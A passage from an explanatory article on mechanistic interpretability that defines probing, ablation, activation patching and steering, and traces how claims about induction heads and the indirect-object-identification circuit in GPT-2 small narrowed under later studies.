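# How well-known interpretability claims narrowed, and what that predicts for new ones

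## What an interpretability claim says and how it can shrink

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models. Developers design how a network is trained, but they don't write the procedures it learns, which end up spread over millions or billions of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for those procedures inside the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) compares this to reverse engineering and divides the work into three steps: take the network apart, form a hypothesis about what each component does, and test the hypothesis.

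Many of the best-known interpretability results are claims that a particular part of a model does a particular job. Several of these claims survived later tests only in a weaker form. The part turned out to be one of several that do the job, the finding carried over only partly from a small model to large ones, or the part had less causal influence than the first experiments suggested. Whether this record helps predict how well new results will hold up is a practical question, because AI research agents (language-model systems that plan, run and write up experiments with little human direction) are producing more of them.

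### Inside a transformer

Most of the results discussed here concern transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these lists, and each layer adds its output to each list. Researchers call the running total at each token's position the residual stream.

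Attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model predicts the next word from the numbers at the last position, "in". Before the first layer, those numbers contain nothing about towers or Paris, so that information has to come from earlier positions. A head computes weights over the positions up to and including the current one, uses them to combine information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress that where a head takes information from and what information it takes are separable, so researchers can study them one at a time.

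An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It puts the numbers at that position through a nonlinear function and adds the output back to them. In the example, an MLP layer might turn information about the Eiffel Tower into information about Paris, and a head in a higher layer might then carry "Paris" to the end of the prompt.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole step as a sum. Leaving out a rescaling operation, the stream after layer ℓ is

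$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention heads have added their share. Since every component contributes by addition, a researcher can remove or replace one contribution and leave the others to run as before. The numbers that a component puts out on a given input are its activations. A circuit is a small subset of components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a particular task. For the Eiffel Tower prompt it might consist of one MLP layer, one head above it and the connection between them.

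### Probes, ablation, patching and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. To build one for landmarks, they would run the model on a few thousand sentences about landmarks, record the activations at layer 12, label each sentence by whether its landmark is in France, and fit a formula that predicts the label from the activations. If the probe gets 92% right on new sentences about the same landmarks, the activations contain the information in a form that the probe can extract, but the model's later layers may never use it.

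The 92% also needs to be compared with a null baseline, which is the result the method gives when there is nothing to find. A common approach, which Barez and colleagues recommend, is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the real score. If researchers label the landmarks "France" or "not France" by coin toss and the probe still reaches 88%, it has mostly memorised landmarks. A network with random weights can also serve as a baseline.

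Ablation removes a component's contribution. The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt, replaces one head's output and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the probability of "Paris" drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the head mattered on this prompt and with this replacement. The researcher needs to state the replacement because each kind disturbs the model differently. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists zero, an average, a random value and the component's value on another input.

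Researchers also usually use ablation to score a circuit. They ablate everything outside it and compare what is left with the full model. If the full model scores "Paris" 4 points higher than "Rome" and the circuit alone scores it 3 points higher, the circuit's faithfulness is 75%. Barez and colleagues call this ratio a sufficiency score, and note that researchers often reserve "faithful" for a circuit whose removal also destroys the behaviour.

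Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) pair the Eiffel Tower prompt with "The Colosseum is in". A researcher records a head's output on the Colosseum prompt, runs the Eiffel Tower prompt, and replaces that head's output with the recorded one. If the model now answers "Rome", the head's output carries information that distinguishes the two answers.

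Activation patching works in two directions, which test different things. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the difference with a tiny circuit that should complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head brings "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one MLP neuron responds when both words are there. Noising copies activations from a run on an altered prompt into the normal run, to test whether a component is necessary. It picks out the word inputs, the head and the neuron, since damaging any of them breaks the completion. Denoising copies normal activations into the run on the altered prompt, to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. It picks out only the neuron, because restoring the head still leaves "Peace" missing. When either of two components could do the job alone, the pattern reverses, so restoring one brings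 the answer back but damaging one changes nothing.

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To get a direction for France, a researcher might average the activations over sentences about French landmarks and subtract the average over sentences about Italian ones. The researcher then adds this difference, multiplied by some strength, at every step while the model writes about an unnamed city. If the text starts to mention the Seine, the direction can be used to control the output. This doesn't establish that the model normally represents countries along that direction, because the added difference may mix several concepts or affect the output by a route that ordinary text never activates.

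### Number, scope and relation

Someone who makes the invented claim "head H is the mechanism for task T in language models" commits to three things. "The" means there is only one such mechanism, "in language models" sets the scope, and "is the mechanism for" states a relation between the head and the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues list seven common gaps between what an interpretability result seems to imply and what the evidence covers, and these gaps fit fairly well under number, scope and relation.

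Writers most easily overstate the number of mechanisms without noticing, because the only difference in wording is between "a mechanism" and "the mechanism". An experiment that finds a head able to do the job has found a mechanism. Calling it the mechanism requires ruling out the others, which many experiments cannot do. Explanations that the available evidence cannot distinguish form an equivalence class. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the idea with two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will never distinguish them, but a magnet will. Similarly, two circuits that respond identically to every ablation tried so far belong to one equivalence class, and more ablations of the same sort will not shrink it.

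Scope covers models, their sizes and their inputs. The inputs deserve more suspicion than they usually get, since "task T" in practice means a set of prompts that researchers chose to represent T. Head numbers identify heads only within one model, so head 5 of layer 9 in one model has no special connection to the head with the same number in another. A claim about H "in language models" must therefore mean that other models contain some head with the same function, or more loosely that they follow the same algorithm with different parts. Barez and colleagues call convergence on the algorithm weak universality and convergence on the internal representations strong universality. Evidence for weak universality does not establish strong universality.

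### The causal ladder

The relation in a claim can be placed on a scale often called the causal ladder, which ranks questions at three levels. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sets it out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). The bottom rung, association, is about what goes together. For example, people who took aspirin this morning probably have more headaches than people who did not, but that doesn't show that aspirin causes headaches. The middle rung, intervention, is about what changes when somebody acts, such as whether my headache will go if I take aspirin. The top rung, the counterfactual, is about a single case that has already happened, such as whether my headache would have gone without the aspirin I took. According to Pearl, evidence from a lower rung cannot answer a question from a higher one. A good trial can show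 that aspirin helps on average, but not whether it cured my headache.

Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to a chatbot's refusals of harmful requests. If a probe on some layer predicts whether the model will refuse, this shows only that refusal is readable from the layer. If overwriting the layer's activations makes the model refuse more often, this is causal evidence that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions of the test. It does not establish that the layer is the refusal mechanism or that the effect would hold for new kinds of prompt. The counterfactual question is which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it complied with.

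In their view, most patching experiments belong on the middle rung, even when the write-up sounds counterfactual, because the top rung also requires an account of what stays fixed while one variable changes. Patching does seem able to answer counterfactual questions about raw activations, since a researcher can rerun the network on the same prompt without random sampling, overwrite one activation, and see exactly what the output would have been. It can't as easily show whether the model would have refused if it had represented the request as harmful, because overwriting the activation may change other things along with that representation.

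Claims on the middle rung also vary in strength. "Changing H changes the output" is weaker than "restoring H is enough to bring the answer back", and neither implies "the answer fails without H". The head in the Nobel Peace example is necessary but not sufficient. Joshi and colleagues go further and treat strict necessity for a particular input as counterfactual.

### Narrowing and refutation

A claim narrows when a later test leaves a weaker version of it standing, with a loss in number, scope or relation. The invented claim can weaken like this:

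| Part | Original | Weaker | Weaker still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | H is the mechanism for T | H is the main one of several mechanisms for T | H is one of many mechanisms for T, and not the main one |
| Scope | in language models | in small language models | in one small model, on short sentences built from a template |
| Relation | H carries out T | removing H lowers accuracy on T, on average | H's activations predict success at T |

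A claim can narrow in several ways at once. It may end up as "In one small model, on template sentences, H is one of many heads whose removal lowers accuracy on T", which is still a respectable finding but would have drawn little attention. The parts of a claim also interact. If a second head takes over whenever H is missing, ablating H may change nothing, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that H has no causal role, when the actual error was calling H "the" head for T, as if no other head could do it.

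Strictly speaking, every narrowing refutes the original wording, since a single language model without a counterpart to H makes the general statement false. It is more useful to call a claim refuted only when no narrower version of it remains true. Suppose someone repeats the first experiment on the same model and prompts, and finds that the code had ablated the wrong head and that H does nothing. Then no row of the table keeps a true entry, and the claim is refuted. A claim whose relation has been weakened to prediction is also refuted if the probe does no better than its null baseline. If a different head, G, turns out to have the effect attributed to H, the original claim is still refuted, and the finding about G is a new claim.

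A claim that nobody has checked in large models has not narrowed, even if its scope is doubtful. Claims can also widen, sometimes in one part while they narrow in another. For example, researchers might give up the idea that H works alone, which weakens the claim about how many heads are needed, and then find that every large model contains a group of heads that does T, which widens the claim's scope.

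Judging how far a claim has shrunk requires agreement on what the original claim was. Suppose the paper behind the invented claim reports ablating H in one small model on 200 template sentences, its abstract refers to "the mechanism for T", and a blog post then claims to explain how language models do T. A later study finds two more heads that do the same job in the same model. The blog post's claim has shrunk a lot, but the sentence in the results section still holds in full because it reported only what happened when H was removed. The abstract is harder to judge. Joshi and colleagues, who audited the wording of published claims, concede that "the circuit" may be just a naming habit, a way to refer to the circuit that the researchers found, but they point out that someone who skims the abstract may conclude that there is no other. It would be unfair to count the narrowing of the blog post's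 claim against the paper, but too generous to judge the paper only by the most careful sentence in its results section, since the same people wrote the abstract.

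## Induction heads: a claim that narrowed in all three ways

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use what its prompt contains without any change to its weights. For example, a model that has read three English words with their French translations will often translate a fourth. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that one kind of attention head, the induction head, might account for most of this ability in transformers of any size. Later work has weakened that claim in number, scope and relation, and has explained much of why the first experiments suggested a stronger one.

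### How an induction head completes a pattern

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. After A B … A, it makes B more likely. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and some lines later reaches "Mrs" again, and treat each word as one token. The completion takes two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies into each position the identity of the token just before it. The numbers at "Dursley" now also record that the preceding token was "Mrs".
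2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "Mrs", with those records at every earlier position. The match is at "Dursley", so that position gets most of the attention weight.
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" from there to the current position, and its output raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next word.

A standard one-layer model can't do this, because it has no earlier head to write the records that step 2 uses. Since the rule works for any A and B, researchers look for induction heads by repeating a string of random tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't help. They then check which heads attend to the token that followed the current one in the first copy of the string, and promote that token.

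Elhage and colleagues had worked out the mechanism in 2021 in two-layer models without MLP layers. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described how his team tested it in models of that kind. They replaced each head's attention weights with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the damage from ablating the head was repaired. The idealised pattern repaired 99% of the damage for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple A B … A rule repaired about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The two rules together left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained, even in a tiny model.

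### The case from 2022

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning through loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Models usually predict better as they see more of a text, so the researchers took the difference between the loss at the 50th token and at the 500th. They followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the difference jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 within a short window early in training, and induction heads formed in the same window. A gain of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token roughly 1.5 times the probability. One-layer models showed no jump until the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could match on the preceding token.

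The strongest evidence came from small attention-only models, where ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the measured in-context learning. The researchers had no ablations for their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so they relied on the matching timing and on a few heads in the largest model that passed the random-token test but also did something more abstract. One attended to the matching words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. From such examples they conjectured a "fuzzy" kind of induction, in which the earlier pair only has to resemble the current one.

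They graded their own evidence, separating the claim that induction heads contribute something from the claim that they contribute most of it:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Most of in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

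The claim that attracted attention is the one in the bottom right-hand corner.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that encode the task a prompt demonstrates. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task, such as ten pairs of opposites followed by a new word. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated any task. They patched one head's average output into the run on the shuffled prompt and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

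A small number of heads had most of the effect. The sum of their average outputs is the function vector for the task. Todd and colleagues used ten of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 5.5% of answers right across six tasks, and adding the function vector raised this to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the figure rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These percentages cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. The researchers did not present function vectors as a complete account of in-context learning. They noticed that the heads attended mainly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would, though not all of them behaved this way on repeated random text.

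### Removing one kind of head and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. Their induction score uses 50 random tokens, r, followed by a second copy, r′:

$$S_I(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

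Each term is the attention weight that head a, at the i-th token of the second copy, gives to the token that followed that same token in the first copy. The weights are averaged over 1,000 random sequences, and the result is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The function-vector score follows Todd and colleagues:

$$S_{FV}(a \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here p̃ is a prompt with shuffled answers, f(·)[y] is the probability the model gives to the correct answer y, and ā^t is the head's average output on intact prompts for task t. If the patch raises the probability of the correct answer from 5% to 12%, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt. This method is the denoising form of activation patching.

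For the ablations, Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads on 26 of the study's 45 tasks and measured few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers after ten examples, on the other 19. They ablated the top-scoring 1% to 20% of heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from ablating random heads.

In the first round, removing induction heads or function-vector heads did more harm than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads did the most. But the two kinds were hard to separate. In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2% on both scores, but a typical top function-vector head still ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating the top 10% of heads by induction score therefore also removes many of the best function-vector heads.

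In the second round, Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by sparing the top 2% of heads by function-vector score when they ablated induction heads, and the top 2% by induction score when they ablated function-vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still did serious harm, and the gap between the effects of removing the two types of head widened with model size.

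The few-shot test somewhat favors heads chosen by the function-vector score, because that score already measures a causal effect on few-shot prompts, while the induction score only measures where a head attends on random tokens. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Exclusion also leaves intact any head that does both jobs. The experiment therefore shows that heads that do little besides induction hardly matter for few-shot accuracy in the larger models, but it doesn't rule out that induction contributes in heads that do both.

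### Why the two results disagree

Yin and Steinhardt trace the disagreement to three causes, which correspond fairly closely to the three parts of the claim.

They consider the choice of measure most important. Olsson and colleagues measured the fall in loss between two points in a text, while most other researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads changed the loss measure more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. Ablating function-vector heads had the larger effect on few-shot accuracy. This narrows the claim in number, because "the mechanism of in-context learning" implied one ability with one main mechanism, and there turned out to be at least two abilities that depend on different heads.

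Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the protocol on new 3-billion-parameter models and found the same split. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a similar amount at most positions in the text, while removing induction heads raised it more at later positions. This helps explain the split, because a measure that subtracts late loss from early loss largely cancels the first increase and keeps the second. The subtraction also hides that, in their ordinary model, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads even for predicting late tokens.

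The correlation between the two kinds of head confounds the relation in the claim. Other researchers had ablated induction heads and seen few-shot accuracy fall, which looked like good causal evidence. But the ablation removed two correlated properties at once, and the researchers attributed the effect to the one they had used to select the heads. When Yin and Steinhardt separated the two, a high induction score still correlated with importance for few-shot learning, but in larger models it no longer identified the cause.

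In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, so someone who studied only models of that size could not have seen the difference that appears in larger ones. Below 160 million parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that ablating either kind of head affected the loss measure no more than random ablation did. That fits poorly with the "medium, causal" grade for small models with MLP layers, although the two groups studied different models and Yin and Steinhardt did not ablate the mixed heads.

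### From induction head to function-vector head

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked both kinds of head through training, using snapshots of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had started with high induction scores, which declined as the new function developed, but no head changed in the opposite direction.

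Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. Induction may help a head learn a more effective mechanism that then replaces it, or function-vector heads may combine induction with other mechanisms, which lowers their induction scores as their attention spreads. They lean towards the first, because function-vector heads with little induction left still matter a great deal. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, which the first conjecture does not explain. They suggest suppressing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

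Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a similar experiment. They trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same text, but for one they left out the training signal on the 31.7% of tokens that an induction head could have predicted. After 5,000 steps, the normal model repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the altered one with 13.3%. A control model trained without the signal on the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5%, so the drop in copying was not caused by training on fewer tokens.

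The altered model could still do few-shot learning. On 34 tasks whose answers a model has to produce rather than copy, such as naming a country's capital, it averaged 19.5% and the normal model 20.6%. When the correct answer never appeared among the examples, the altered model scored higher, 22.1% to 15.1%. Function-vector heads still formed and still mattered. The loss measure from 2022 got worse over the altered model's training, which supports the view that the measure mainly tracks copying.

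This kind of few-shot learning therefore does not require many strong induction heads to appear suddenly. A weaker claim, that induction heads are a stepping stone to it, remains possible because the altered model kept some ability to copy and one of its heads still scored above 80% on the attention test. The main comparison used only one training run per condition, though two further runs and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends.

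### Copying tokens and copying meanings

The copying mechanism itself has held up well. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a simple equation using batch size and context length predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. The heads also remain causally important in tasks that consist of continuing patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences and severely impaired a 3-billion-parameter model, while ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

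However, copying depends on more than attention heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) describes a gentler test that removed only the strongest induction head in small open models. This had a statistically significant effect on copying in three of them, and a weak effect or none in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth did at least as much damage.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) revived the idea of fuzzy induction in a more precise form. It distinguishes token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, ablating the token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense but left translation intact. Ablating the concept heads damaged its ability to translate and to produce synonyms and antonyms, but did not affect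 nonsense copying. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have repeated word for word. The separation was less clear in a Pythia model of similar size.

Concept heads overlap with function-vector heads, and in each of two Llama models the same head scored highest on both measures. But patching between translation prompts showed that the two kinds of head have different roles. Patching the concept heads changed the word the model produced but not the language, while patching the function-vector heads did the reverse. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes heads in several models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that pass on an operation, "add one", roughly as an induction head passes on a token. The family of induction mechanisms has therefore widened, although the original token-copying head is no longer thought to explain most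 in-context learning.

Researchers are also refining the function-vector account. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models on two rule-learning tasks and found that some support the correct answer while others suppress it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one case, ablating both groups together left the model's average preference for the correct answer almost unchanged, so testing them only as one group might have suggested that they did nothing. Kapl and colleagues found that the balance between induction and function-vector heads also depends on how a model is built. Models that reuse or duplicate layers relied more on induction heads, even for few-shot tasks, although function-vector heads still mattered more for those tasks.

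### What the 2022 paper had anticipated

Olsson and colleagues foresaw much of this. They distinguished the two meanings of in-context learning and explained why they chose the loss measure. They warned that some shared cause might produce both induction heads and the jump in in-context learning, and that the mechanism could change later in training while their score stayed constant. They also suggested that large models might have room for other heads that combine information across layers, and that together these could matter more than induction heads. Function-vector heads fit this description reasonably well. The abstract says only that induction heads "might constitute the mechanism", so the claim narrowed partly because later readers had dropped the "might".

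"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" did not foresee how far its loss measure would diverge from few-shot learning. It said the measure correlates on average with performance on specific tasks, and it tested its claim mainly through loss, with translation and pattern matching as further support. It also asked why, if large models worked differently from small ones, none of its measurements showed any sign of it. Yin and Steinhardt's results suggest that this was because the measurements tracked loss and attention to repeated tokens, neither of which detects function-vector heads well.

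## From the circuit for a task to one circuit among several

The claim about induction heads narrowed partly because "in-context learning" covered at least two abilities. A claim about one small, precisely defined task should be less likely to narrow. The best-known such claim concerns indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, does this. Other researchers have since found many more circuits for the task in the same model. They disagree about whether the model has many mechanisms for the task or one mechanism that a search can isolate as many different circuits.

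### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The researchers identified 26 heads in seven groups that together carry out this rule. Three groups do the main work:

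- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) act at the end of the prompt. They read that record and turn the attention of the name movers away from "John".
- Name mover heads also act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

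Previous-token heads and induction heads provide a second way to detect the repetition, so the induction heads here signal a repeated name instead of predicting the next word. Another group, the negative name movers, lowers the score of whichever name it attends to, making the model less confident in "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculate that this protects the model from large losses when it is wrong.

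They found the heads by working backwards from the output with a refinement of activation patching called path patching. It replaces a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along chosen paths, such as the direct path to the model's output. Replacing the direct contributions of three heads sharply reduced the preference for "Mary", and the researchers called these heads name movers. Replacing the direct contributions of two other heads, 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) and 11.10, increased it. To check that name movers copy names in general, the researchers computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the top five outputs in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

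The circuit contains only attention heads, and the MLP layers kept running throughout. It did well on several tests of whether it reproduced the model's behaviour and contained everything the model used, but it failed the hardest tests. Wang and colleagues called it "a circuit" in their subtitle, and others soon wrote of "the IOI circuit".

### Backup heads and the hydra effect

The seventh group of heads already gave reason to doubt that the task had a single circuit. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other heads that normally do little of this work began to copy the name. The researchers called these backup name movers and warned that they complicate any search for a complete mechanism, because ablating part of the model changes the structure a researcher finds.

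McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters, using factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred answer, and how far that score dropped when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt. The drop should be at least as large as the direct contribution, since the replacement removes that contribution and may also break later components that depended on it. For most layers and prompts, the drop was smaller. If a layer contributes 3 points directly and the score drops by only 1 point without it, the rest of the model has made up the other 2.

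In the examples that McGrath and colleagues examined closely, ablating one attention layer caused a later one to contribute more. Part of the recovery came from late MLP layers, which normally suppress the preferred answer but suppressed it less when it was already weak. The compensation was partial, despite the effect's name. It also appeared without dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and would be an obvious explanation for backup components.

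Self-repair makes ablation understate what a component does in the undamaged model. That model could still rely on a single main mechanism, because a backup component that works only after damage plays no part in normal operation.

### Two sheaves with 96 edges in common

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a model contains many structurally different circuits for the same task, all active in normal operation.

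A sheaf is a strict kind of circuit made up of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. Replacing activations outside a circuit with averages or with activations from another prompt leaves some useful information in place, such as the fact that a name should come next. A sheaf has to work with every edge outside it set to zero. Removing the sheaf from the full model should also destroy performance.

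The search gives every edge e an adjustable score, which a function σ turns into a number between 0 and 1 that controls whether the edge stays. It then adjusts the scores, leaving the model's weights alone, to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + a\,L_{\text{size}} + b\,L_{\text{rest}} + c\,L_{\text{reuse}}$$

The weights a, b and c set the balance between the terms. The first three terms reward doing the task, using few edges, and leaving nothing outside the sheaf that can do the task. The fourth is new:

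$$L_{\text{reuse}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here R is the set of edges in a sheaf from an earlier search, E is the set of all edges, and l_e is the score of edge e. The term penalizes reusing edges from R, which pushes the second search toward a different solution.

This produced two sheaves for IOI in GPT-2 small, and both chose the right name every time. Sheaf A has 1,158 edges and sheaf B has 1,289. They share 96, which is 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, but it is about twice what two random sets would share, even though the search penalised sharing. Sheaf A contains 3.56% of all edges in the model, so a random set of 1,289 edges would include about 0.0356 × 1,289 ≈ 46 of sheaf A's edges.

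The same calculation puts their other IOI results in perspective:

| Search | Edges per sheaf | Edges shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs with the penalty | 1,158 and 1,289 | 96 | 46 |
| Two runs without it | 897 and 971 | 292 | 27 |
| Twenty runs with the penalty | 929 on average | 11 in all twenty | close to 0 |

Without the penalty, two runs from different random starting points share about eleven times as many edges as expected by chance. This baseline is crude because it treats all edges as equally likely, even though any working sheaf has to connect the input to the output. Still, the searches clearly select some edges more often than others, and the penalty makes them select those edges less often.

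The two sheaves differ mainly in their edges, the connections between components. They share 64% of the components that appear in either, but each uses around 70% of the model's components, so two random selections of that size would share about 54%. Chen and colleagues found similarly low edge overlap, between 4% and 11%, on their other benchmark tasks, which cover grammar and Python documentation. The pattern also appeared in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters.

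### From eleven edges to three

The twenty sheaves averaged 99.6% accuracy and together covered almost a quarter of the model's edges. The set of edges common to every sheaf shrank as more sheaves were compared, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence against a common core. But eleven edges appear in all twenty sheaves, far more than expected by chance, and those eleven alone scored over 90%.

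The researchers then searched within the eleven for the smallest set that still worked, and found a sheaf of three edges with 86.7% accuracy. The first edge runs from the input to the first MLP layer, the second from that layer to head 10.7, and the third from that head to the output. Removing any one of them from the otherwise intact model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two reduced it to about 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. When the researchers excluded all three edges from the search, it no longer found sheaves with accuracy above 80%.

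The three edges look like a core, but Chen and colleagues reply that this matters only when IOI counts as one task. They split the prompts by whether the right answer is the first or the second name in the sentence, searched each half without the three edges, and again found small sheaves that worked well. However, each half is an easier task. If the answer is always the first name, a sheaf can succeed by position alone, without detecting which name occurs twice. The split shows that the three edges are replaceable on each half, but it is weaker evidence about the full task that Wang and colleagues set out to explain.

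### Does a sheaf show what the intact model uses?

A sheaf shows that a set of edges can do the task when the rest of the model is disabled. GPT-2 small normally runs with every part active, and three of the results above suggest caution about using a sheaf to infer what the model does in that case.

Removing sheaf A from the full model reduces accuracy to 46%, about chance, although 1,193 of sheaf B's 1,289 edges remain. If A and B were independent routes to the answer, B should still have worked. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both, or B works only when the rest of the model is inactive. Neither possibility fits well with A and B being complete mechanisms that operate in parallel.

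Head 10.7 produces the right answer in the three-edge sheaf, even though it is a negative name mover in the intact model and works against the right answer there. The likely reason is that the sheaf includes no edge into the part of the head that determines where it attends, so the head spreads its attention evenly over the prompt. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so a head that lowers the scores of the names it attends to will lower the score of "John" more. This solves IOI, but there is little reason to think the intact model relies on it.

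The number of solutions also depends on how much a circuit has to reproduce. Chen and colleagues ran another search method, Edge Pruning, with two different goals. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their edges when circuits only had to favour the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The researchers think the second goal preserves edges unrelated to the task. The stricter goal may equally rule out circuits that get the answer right in ways the model doesn't.

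Zero ablation cannot explain all of the variety, however. ACDC is an automated method that removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a set threshold. It also gave different circuits when the researchers changed only the order in which it examined the heads within a layer, and in those runs it filled the removed edges with activations from other prompts rather than zeros. The circuits had 353 edges on average, and 174 edges appeared in all of them.

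Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose that each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the output, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. There are $\binom{E}{s}$ ways to choose s edges out of E, a number that grows extremely fast. Once it exceeds the number of distinguishable outputs, at least two circuits must have nearly the same effect, and with enough circuits, some such pair will share few edges. This counting argument doesn't show that either circuit does the task, so the proof assumes that the circuits' outputs stay close to the full model's.

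The experiments therefore show that many small sets of edges are each sufficient for IOI under the conditions of the search, so accuracy alone doesn't justify calling any one of them "the" circuit. It is still unknown whether the intact model uses several mechanisms at once.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, asked whether circuits that look different also compute different things. Their main task is pure copying. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the model's training text. They ran ACDC 75 times, with three repetitions for each combination of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) and five conditions (four frequency bands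 and a control that mixed them).

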